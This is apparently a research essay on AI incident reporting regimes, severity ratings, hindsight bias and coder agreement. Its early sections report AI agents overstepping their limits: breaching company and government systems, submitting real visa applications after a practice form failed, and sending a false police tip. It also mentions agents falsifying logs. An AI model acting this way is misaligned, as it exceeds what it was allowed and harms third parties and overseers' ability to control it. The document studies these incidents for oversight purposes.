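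The position in the EU is also unclear. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. But the breach may not have been a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because it didn't clearly cause any of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

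The breach is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents could break into other companies' systems. But if a risk score had given this a high chance of happening, anyone who tested the score against California's mandatory reports would find no matching incident. Most of the public evidence came from OpenAI's own account and from an outside investigation that OpenAI allowed. The investigators could examine an 18-day period and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

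Narrow legal wording has hidden incidents in other fields too. Wei and Heim describe state data breach laws that exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key. After some states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches in those states fell by 13.1%. The fall suggests that the exemption had also led companies to protect data less carefully.

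Companies may not be reporting even the incidents that qualify under California's SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Companies revealed other incidents voluntarily, often after long delays. OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

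*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't notice until late September, and told the police in early October.

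Because of these delays, counts for recent months are always too low. Anyone who counted July's incidents in August would have missed the false tip. A score that predicted such behaviour would have looked wrong in August and better in October, only because the July count had been updated.

The models were more capable and had more freedom to act than earlier ones, but companies were also searching harder for incidents, so this series of disclosures does not necessarily show a sudden rise in dangerous behaviour. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

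Differences in how hard companies look for incidents also distort comparisons between them. A ranking based on disclosures would penalise a company that searched its logs carefully, which would discourage every company from searching.

Automated monitoring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

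A company could measure its own detection rate by planting staged incidents in its logs. If its monitors caught 60 of 100 staged incidents, 12 real discoveries would suggest a true total of about 20. Real incidents may be harder to spot than staged ones, especially if agents falsify their logs, so the true total could be higher. Even a rough detection rate would make two companies' disclosures easier to compare.

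### The US federal process

In October 2026 the US government began to set up a reporting system of its own. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for these disclosures. Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report.

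The day after Michael's appointment, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for training and testing AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so compromises the limits or human oversight its operator set up. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause.

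This definition is much broader than California's. The Hugging Face breach appears to meet it, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications do too. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It gives companies a way to report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

A federal record of this kind could be used to check scores that predict whether agents will stay within their limits. It would be less suitable for checking scores that predict harm to people, because an agent can break a rule without hurting anyone. Because participation is voluntary, a low count could mean that a company's agents behaved well or that the company didn't report violations.

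### Proposals for better reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy institute GovAI, responds to the Hugging Face breach. It recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must keep.

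Including near misses would make the records much larger, which helps with rare harms. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But near misses can test a score for serious harm only if they have the same causes as serious harm, and a developer with better monitoring will still report more of them.

Other proposals concern who should report. Matias and Zhang criticise the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the resources used to train a model. They would also consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. The original developer of a model that anyone can download may never see what goes wrong, so Matias and Zhang want companies further down the supply chain to report too. A European Commission poll suggests reporting by downstream companies matters for ordinary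 products as well. Consumers who reported a problem went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time.

Companies also need a reason to be candid, because writing incidents down carries legal risk. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. Abraham and colleagues propose something similar, with reporting deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity.

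The best-known example is in aviation, where pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish the people who file them. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. But when the US railway regulator copied the idea, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

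Such protections might help companies learn more from incidents without making the records suitable for testing scores. If careful companies use a safe harbor more than careless ones do, the careful ones will again look more dangerous. Testing a score also requires an estimate of how many incidents the reporting system misses. This has been done in aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems.

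Comparing incident rates requires knowing how much each system is used, but none of GovAI's seven recommendations is for developers to publish usage figures. For agents, the equivalent of miles driven for cars might be the number of tasks they attempt or the hours they run, with separate figures for agents that can access the internet.

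## Severity ratings and hindsight bias

Suppose that two self-driving cars run the same software and have the same fault: for two seconds, each stops detecting objects ahead. One car has a pedestrian in front of it and kills her. The other is on an empty road and drives on. If a database held both events, a rater who had to give each one a severity could be rating any of three things:

- Actual harm is what happened. It was a death for one car and nothing for the other.
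- Potential harm is what the failure could have done, weighted by how likely each result was. It was the same for both cars, assuming that either could have met a pedestrian.
- Degree of failure is how far the system fell short of what it should have done. It was also the same for both cars.

How badly a system fails can be a poor guide to how much harm the failure could cause. A music app that ignores all of its settings has failed badly but can hardly hurt anyone. A car that is slightly slow to detect a pedestrian in thick fog has failed much less but may still kill her.

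A rater has to know the outcome to rate actual harm. But if the outcome influences a rating of potential harm or degree of failure, the same failure will get different ratings. This matters for testing risk scores because people usually assign a score before any harm occurs, when they can score only potential harm and degree of failure. The software in the two cars would have had one score, which can't match both a "catastrophic" and a "negligible" rating.

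A tester could avoid the problem by using actual harm alone, and this works with enough records. If a pedestrian is in the way in 2% of such failures and always dies, 1,000 failures will cause about 20 deaths, which gives the right average. But a database may hold only ten records of a given failure. Even in a random sample of ten, there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none involved a death, and the failure would look harmless. The sample wouldn't be random either, because journalists are more likely to report severe cases. Ratings of potential harm need far fewer records, provided that the actual outcome doesn't influence the raters.

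### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, once we know that it happened. The founding experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

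Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the importance of British officers learning caution after early defeats at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read of a British victory, and at 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha victory.

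When Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. It gained 8.7 when students had to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome. Neither gain was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so asking people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce the bias.

For the car that killed a pedestrian, hindsight bias would make a pedestrian's presence seem more likely than it was. In Fischhoff's data, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds, with a larger effect for unlikely outcomes. If the same applied here, a rater would put the chance of a pedestrian at about 4% or more instead of 2%, at least doubling the estimate of potential harm.

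Later research suggests a real but modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.39, if one random person knows the outcome and another doesn't, the one who knows would give it a higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% without the bias.

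Direct replications of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful one from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The failures are a reason not to apply Fischhoff's 10.8 points to incident ratings as a fixed correction, though they don't outweigh the meta-analyses.

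### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Unlike hindsight bias, it doesn't depend on a mistake about probability. Someone who accepts that a pedestrian had a 2% chance of being there may still think the fatal failure was worse than the harmless one.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated this effect by stating the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 higher.

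Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should consider the outcome, and seven said no. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome.

A doctor might know something that the case description leaves out, in which case a death would be evidence of a bad decision. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* with a larger sample of 692 people and also found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

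Hindsight bias affects experts too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except for the injury, which they changed from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The ratings differed significantly between the two versions in 15 of the 21 pairs.

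This study is the closest of the three to rating AI incidents, because professionals judged written accounts of things that had gone wrong. The bias may be smaller in databases with detailed coding rules, since the anaesthetists relied on their own sense of reasonable practice.

Courts have the same problem. The law in many countries allows judges and juries to consider only what a defendant could reasonably have known at the time, but hindsight bias routinely affects their judgments (Roese and Vohs, 2012). So although lawsuits may be a useful record of actual harm, a court's finding of negligence is weaker evidence of how badly the developer failed.

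### When the outcome is evidence

The outcome is sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that we can use it to learn what the decision-maker knew and, when similar decisions recur, to learn about the probabilities. For example, drawing a red card is evidence about a deck of unknown composition, but not about an ordinary deck, whose composition we already know.

Most AI incidents resemble the unknown deck, because outsiders seldom know how often a failure occurs or what the system's developers knew. A first death may reveal that a failure can kill, but that lesson applies equally to the car on the empty road. A rater should therefore raise the potential harm of both failures by the same amount, because only luck made one of them fatal.

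### Language models as raters

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate severity, so it matters whether models have the same biases as people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models for hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, they learned that one outcome had happened and then estimated what they would have predicted from the situation alone.

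GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no sign of hindsight bias when the prompt also included an instruction to set the outcome aside. Their estimates were slightly lower than those made without knowing the outcome, as if they had overcorrected. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 percentage points and Gemini's, at its high reasoning setting, by 0.85. Even then, Sonnet's estimates were probably no more than about 2 points above its original predictions, a much smaller shift than in Fischhoff's students.

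The results are encouraging, but they don't always hold when the procedure changes slightly. When Jhang asked Gemini for five weighted estimates instead of one, at the same setting, the reconstructed predictions rose by more than 4 points. The situations also come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines did shift towards the known outcome.

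Neither study asked models to rate the severity of an AI incident. A one-sentence outcome is easier to set aside than a long news story about a death. A model that estimates probabilities well could also still show outcome bias when it judges how badly a system failed. Repeating the anaesthesia experiment with incident reports would test this directly, and would be easy to do with a model.

### The severity scales in use

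The two main schemes for describing harm in the AI Incident Database (AIID) mostly record actual harm. The older one comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scheme separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Its categories include harm to physical health or safety, financial loss and violations of human rights. It also separates harm events from near misses and from issues, where harm might occur in future. By 2024, annotators had applied it to 214 incidents.

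The near-miss label separates potential harm from actual harm, but it doesn't record how severe the potential harm was. A near miss that could have killed a bus full of people gets the same label as one that could have dented a bumper. Paeth and colleagues use Incident 8, an early AIID record about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, as an example of a near harm. How badly someone could have been hurt depends on the speed of the cars and the traffic at the junction.

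The MIT tracker adds severity levels for 13 categories of harm, with five levels in each, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of the categories are based on CSET's, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A model run by the company Arcola AI assigns the levels based on AIID's reports.

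Since these levels describe the harm from an individual incident, the model is right to use the outcome. The problem comes when someone uses the levels to measure how dangerous a type of failure is. The car on the empty road would be rated negligible in every category of direct harm, although it failed in the same way as the car in the fatal case. The tracker's separate ratings of inferred harm might capture some of that danger, but the model also assigns them after reading how the incident ended.

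Outcomes could also affect the tracker's EU AI Act tiers, which the model picks from the same reports. If a reported death makes the model more likely to choose "high-risk", the tiers will match the severity ratings partly because the same news story influenced both.

Even actual harm isn't always observable. Paeth and colleagues describe reports that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. They write that for intangible harms like this, it is hard to know whether harm definitely occurred or only might have. In such cases, a rating of "actual" severity is partly a guess about potential harm, and the way the incident was reported is likely to affect it.

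### How news stories carry the outcome

A news story would still reflect the death even if the sentence mentioning it were removed. A reporter covering the fatal crash would probably look for earlier complaints about the software, interview former employees and ask experts what the company should have done. Nobody would do this for the car on the empty road, and its failure might be recorded only as a line in a log. A rater would therefore have two very different accounts of the same fault.

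*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding news text that could bias readers, lists several signs of hindsight bias. They include phrases such as "anyone could have seen this coming", claims that people "should have known", and a selection of early warnings that leaves out the uncertainty at the time. The selection is the hardest to correct because every warning in the story may be real, and the rater can't see the many similar warnings that weren't followed by an incident.

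*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures a similar effect in medicine. It examines tests in which language models diagnose patients from written cases. Many of the cases come from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know what was wrong. Models found the diagnosis much more easily from these texts than from versions reconstructed from records made when the patient arrived. The difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the later texts may also contain more information for ordinary reasons. But one of the later texts stops before the physical examination, which suggests that a doctor's knowledge of the diagnosis can affect how they describe the earlier history.

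### Ratings made before any harm

Rating severity before anything happens would keep the outcome from influencing the rating. The rating would also describe potential harm, as a risk score does. But raters may disagree too much for their ratings to serve as ground truth.

In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of this kind while testing a tool that helps people foresee the harms of AI applications. Forty-two people listed 989 possible harms from four applications: an email summariser, an article summariser, a classifier for toxic text and a maths tutor. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI then judged the harms, with three raters assigned to each harm. They rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would severely affect the person concerned.

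The raters agreed barely more than they would have by chance, with an average weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters gave this harm 1, 3 and 4 out of 4 for severity, and 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood. Wang and colleagues think that raters' backgrounds explain much of the disagreement, and that someone who knew how journalists use such tools might have taken the harm more seriously.

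Averaging over more raters would increase reliability, but slowly. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.23 under the standard formula for averages (Spearman–Brown). Reaching 0.7, a common minimum for research, would take about 24 raters per harm.

Better instructions might help more. The raters had only a short description of each harm, and the scale didn't define "severely". They weren't specialists in the relevant fields or people likely to suffer the harms. A rater who knew that the summary had named the wrong person as a criminal, and that a national newspaper had printed it, would have to guess less. *FARSIGHT* therefore shows that vague forecasts of harm are unreliable, but it doesn't show that all advance ratings are.

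Knowing the outcome could easily raise agreement among raters, because everyone who reads about a death has the same vivid fact to rely on. But if they were asked to rate potential harm, they may be agreeing about the harm that occurred instead. High agreement among raters who know the outcome is therefore not enough to show that their ratings are sound.

### Hiding the outcome

In blind rating, raters assess a real incident without knowing its outcome, as a forecaster would. An editor describes the system, the setting and the failure, but leaves out the consequences. For the two cars, raters would learn the speed, the type of road, the usual number of pedestrians and the two-second loss of detection, but not whether anyone was there.

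The description raters see should come from records made at the time, such as sensor logs or chat transcripts, because a shortened news story keeps the reporter's choice of details. Public databases rarely have such records. If only news reports exist, an editor can remove later commentary and blame, but raters will still suspect that something bad happened because the event made the news. Mixing in uneventful cases from company logs would make that guess less reliable.

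Language models pose a further problem because they may already know about the incident. *HindsightBench* (2026), a method for detecting such knowledge, cites evidence that models asked about past financial decisions keep an advantage even when researchers remove the names. A model asked to rate an anonymous account of a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian may recognise the Cruise crash of 2023. Using only incidents that happened after the model's training data ends would avoid this but exclude most of AIID.

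The alternative to hiding the outcome is to reveal it and tell the rater not to use it. *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark built from intensive-care records, uses a prompt that gives a model the patient's full history, including the eventual outcome, and warns it not to "conflate outcome with care quality". Jhang's results suggest that such an instruction can work for models, but it hardly worked for Fischhoff's students, so human raters need to be blinded to the outcome.

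Whichever method a database uses, its editors can measure how much the outcome still affects the ratings. Following Caplan and colleagues, an editor would write two versions of each incident with different but plausible endings and give each rater only one. Suppose the average rating of potential harm is 4.2 out of 5 when the pedestrian dies and 2.9 when the road is empty. The failure is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the gap of 1.3 levels. If a risk score places two types of incident less than 1.3 levels apart, the editor can't use these ratings to test whether the score ranks them in the right order.

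### Rating potential and actual harm separately

Recording actual and potential harm in separate fields would stop people from confusing them. Another AIID labelling scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, makes a similar distinction for the causes of incidents by marking each label as "known" or "potential". But separate fields won't help much if the same person fills in both after reading about a death. The rater should first judge potential harm and degree of failure from the blind description and record those answers, then learn the outcome and rate actual harm.

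The instructions also have to define potential harm. If it means the worst that could happen, nearly every fault in a moving car is potentially fatal, and a slight drift within the lane gets the same rating as a failure to see pedestrians. Using the expected harm avoids this, but raters then have to estimate how often each outcome would follow. Hindsight bias affects these estimates, and the *FARSIGHT* raters disagreed on them. A compromise is to ask separately for the most likely harm and the worst realistic harm, with a stated cut-off for "realistic", such as one case in 100.

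Near misses are useful because they show what a failure can do without anyone getting hurt. They are still subject to outcome bias, because a lucky escape is also an outcome. People in Baron and Hershey's experiments judged a risky choice more favorably when it turned out well, and raters may be similarly lenient with a car that ran a red light and hit nothing. Raters therefore need to be blind to the outcome for near misses as much as for accidents.

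Researchers could repeat the anaesthesia experiment with real incidents by pairing each near miss with an accident caused by the same kind of failure. If raters who know the outcomes consistently give the accidents a higher potential severity, and raters who don't know them see no difference, then knowing the outcome probably raised the ratings. This requires databases to keep near misses, which some exclude, and to describe them in as much detail as accidents.

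## Agreement between coders across harm taxonomies

Blind rating can keep the outcome of an incident from influencing its severity rating. But testing a risk score also requires each incident to be in the right category, so different coders have to give the same incident the same labels. Suppose a score ranks privacy failures above physical injuries. If two coders categorize the incidents differently, the score could pass the test with one coder's labels and fail with the other's.

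### One incident in four taxonomies

Coders choose their labels from a taxonomy, a set of defined categories. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore misidentified a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses this incident as a worked example of its taxonomy of harms to children. The table shows one reasonable way to code the incident in four other taxonomies.

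| Taxonomy | Question for the coder | Possible coding |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's harm taxonomy | Did harm occur, and could anyone observe it? | Intangible harm: a violation of the student's rights. No tangible harm, because there was no injury, loss or damage |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Why did the system fail? | Goal: detect weapons (known). Method: recognise objects in camera images (known). Failure: poor recognition of harmless objects (potential) |
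| MIT's causal and domain taxonomies | What caused the harm, was it intended, when did it arise, and what area of risk does it belong to? | An AI system, unintentionally, after deployment. Domain: AI system safety, failures and limitations. Subdomain: lack of capability or robustness |
| AIAAIC's harm taxonomy | Which harms occurred or were likely? | Human rights: loss of liberty (actual). Psychological: trauma (potential). Physical: bodily injury (potential) |

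All four codings can be correct, but they support different tests. The second and third could be used to check a score that ranks technical failures, while a score that ranks rights violations would need the first or fourth.

The same category name can mean different things in different taxonomies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* codes the handcuffing as a harm to "autonomy", because the student lost his liberty but was not injured. AIAAIC's taxonomy, described in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), also has an autonomy category, but defines autonomy as the ability to make decisions and control one's identity or output. It puts arbitrary arrest under human rights.

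The choice of definitions affects the totals. In the study of children, autonomy is the main harm to the individual in 135 incidents, mostly because of lost rights and freedoms, while human rights is the main harm in only 2. Under AIAAIC's definitions, many of the 135 would probably move to human rights. A risk score that ranked human rights violations highly would therefore look wrong when checked against the study's labels, but might look right against AIAAIC's.

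The count for each type of harm also depends on how many labels coders can give an incident. Coders in the study of children chose one harm to the individual and one to society for each incident, whereas AIAAIC's annotators can list as many harms as they find. The handcuffing would therefore add to AIAAIC's count of psychological harms but not to the other study's.

Little published evidence shows how consistently people apply the four taxonomies. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The paper gives no agreement figures for CSET's taxonomy or for Goals, Methods, and Failures. For the MIT taxonomies, the MIT AI Risk Initiative has compared its classifier with experts, and Allaham and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choice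 of domain usually matched their own.

AIAAIC's working group measured agreement as it developed its taxonomy. Between February and April 2024, its members made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for each incident. Abercrombie and colleagues explain how they used the alpha values to find unclear definitions, but they don't report the values.

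Even a high alpha from those rounds would be weak evidence that other people could use the taxonomy consistently, because the annotators had helped to write the definitions and revised them each week to increase agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. A fair test would need new annotators and new incidents.

### Kappa, alpha and rare harms

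Two coders who label incidents at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of incidents on which the coders agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label.

In the invented example below, two coders read 200 incident reports and mark whether an AI system contributed to a death.

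| | Coder B: death | Coder B: no death |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: death | 2 | 5 |
| Coder A: no death | 5 | 188 |

The coders agree on 190 of the 200 incidents, or 95%. But each marks only 7 incidents (3.5%) as deaths, so they would agree by chance on 0.035² + 0.965², or 93.2%. Kappa is therefore:

(95 − 93.2) / (100 − 93.2) = 0.26

The low kappa fairly describes how well the coders identify deaths. At least one coder marked a death in 12 incidents, and they agreed on only 2 of those. Nearly all of the 95% agreement comes from incidents that both coders thought were not fatal. If each coder had marked half of the incidents as deaths, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

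Kappa is also unstable when a harm is rare. If the coders had agreed on three deaths instead of two, while each still marked seven, kappa would have risen to 0.41. This is a problem for testing risk scores, because the harms that matter most are often the rarest. A reliable estimate of kappa for deaths would need a sample with many more of them.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement instead of agreement:

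α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement observed and De is the disagreement expected by chance. With two coders and a yes-or-no label, alpha is usually very close to kappa, and in this example it is also 0.26. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of coders and with missing labels. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-level severity scale, for example, a researcher can square the distance between labels, so that the four-level gap between "negligible" and "catastrophic" counts 16 times as much as a one-level gap. Two alphas for severity are therefore comparable only if the researchers measured distance in the same way.

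*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* explains Krippendorff's convention, under which an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. On Landis and Koch's scale, which is also common, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". The same level of agreement can therefore sound adequate or doubtful, depending on which scale a paper cites.

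### What researchers have measured

The best agreement figures for incident coding come from four studies with very different tasks:

- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* had two coders label a random 150 of its 1,331 incidents independently. They chose a harm category and a failure mode, meaning the way in which the system or the people around it failed. They also flagged a plausible worst case when the reports could not confirm the harm.
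- Mengesha and colleagues asked panels of raters whether incidents matched a monitoring question. One question was about injuries involving self-driving cars and the other about chatbots and self-harm.
- Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied how companies, courts and others respond to incidents. Annotators gave each record up to five of 32 labels, such as "incident investigation".
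- Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, developed a reporting form for attacks on AI systems. Three of its authors filled it in for five incidents, using tags of their own choosing.

Bieringer and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. The index doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

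| Study | Task | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Harm category | 150 incidents, 2 coders | α = 0.73 | Not reported |
| | Failure mode | Same | α = 0.67 | Not reported |
| | Worst-case flag | Same | κ = 0.58 | Not reported |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match to self-driving question | 3 raters | κ = 0.56 | κ = 0.69 |
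| | Match to chatbot question | 4 raters | κ = 0.68 | κ = 0.81 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Types of response | 300 records, 2 annotators | κ = 0.76 | κ = 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Open tags on a security form | 5 incidents, 3 coders | Jaccard = 0.71 | Jaccard ≈ 0.55 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Types of harm | 39 incidents, over 1,000 annotations | α calculated, values not reported | Not reported |

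The alpha of 0.67 for failure modes is more worrying than it looks, because some of the disagreement concerns the largest categories. Coders had particular trouble separating "violation of contextual norms", such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with 13-year-olds, from failures to comply with regulations or governance rules. These are the largest and third-largest failure modes, with 398 and 227 incidents. If a different pair of coders moved 86 incidents from the first category to the other, the compliance category would become the larger of the two. The paper treats all its findings about failure modes as provisional.

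The coders later discussed their disagreements and settled on one label for each incident. The published alphas measure their agreement before that discussion. The final labels may be better, but another pair of coders could have reached a different consensus.

Unclear instructions cause some disagreements. Popchanovska and colleagues wrote rules for borderline cases but did not include them in the instructions for the annotators or the model. The rules also conflict with one of the paper's examples. Under the rules, a regulator's fine belongs under legal and regulatory action, and the financial category is mainly for compensation and settlements. But the example gives a $10 million fine from a data protection authority both labels, so two annotators who follow the paper carefully could still label such a fine differently.

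The three coders in Bieringer and colleagues' test disagreed most about harm. Two of them had much less experience with harm classification than the third, and the paper concludes that coders need guidelines.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from the table that responses to incidents are easier to label than harms because 0.76 is higher than 0.73. The choice of measure alone can make a large difference. Popchanovska and colleagues' two annotators had:

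- a kappa of 0.76
- a Jaccard index of 0.66
- identical sets of labels for 27% of the records

The coders agreed on about 95% of the decisions about whether a label applied. They had 32 possible labels for each of 300 records, which makes 9,600 decisions, and they differed on 486.

The kappa of 0.76 combines all 32 labels. For "conflict of interest protections", a rare label, the annotators' kappa was only 0.17. Someone testing a claim about conflicts of interest would need the kappa for that label, because the combined figure would be misleading.

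Kappa also depends on the proportion of incidents in the sample that match the question. Suppose that two coders each recognise 90% of the matching incidents and wrongly accept 5% of the others, and that they make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is about 0.72 in a sample where half of the incidents match, but the same coders would have a kappa of about 0.23 in a database where 2% match.

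Mengesha and colleagues made sure their samples included full matches, partial matches and non-matches, and Popchanovska and colleagues deliberately included rare labels. Both choices are sensible, because a random sample might contain almost no examples of a rare category. But the resulting kappas do not measure how well coders would agree across a whole database.

The number of possible answers also affects agreement. In the self-driving test, raters could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate" when judging whether the right kind of harm had occurred. On this question, Mengesha and colleagues' model had a kappa of only 0.51 with people, compared with 0.80 between people. The final decision was whether the incident was a full match, so a disagreement between "false" and "indeterminate" no longer counted. This helps to explain why the model had a kappa of 0.69 on the final decision despite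 its lower agreement on one of the two parts.

Small samples can make agreement look more certain than it is. If two coders agree on all 20 incidents in a test and use more than one label, their kappa is 1.00. But finding no disagreements, like finding no incidents, only sets an upper limit on the true rate. The coders could still disagree on up to about 14% of all incidents.

Agreement is also likely to be higher between coders who already think alike. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts 50 AI failures into six classes and labels how easily someone could have detected each one. The independent annotator who checked the labels had written one of the papers that Bajaj cites as an example of the problem. Bajaj discloses this, but someone new to the subject might have agreed less often. Bajaj also treats every failure in the "evaluation" class as undetected by definition, so two coders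 who agree on that class will automatically agree on detectability.

### Language models as coders

Coding thousands of incidents by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the classifier behind its incident tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it has promised an article on the subject.

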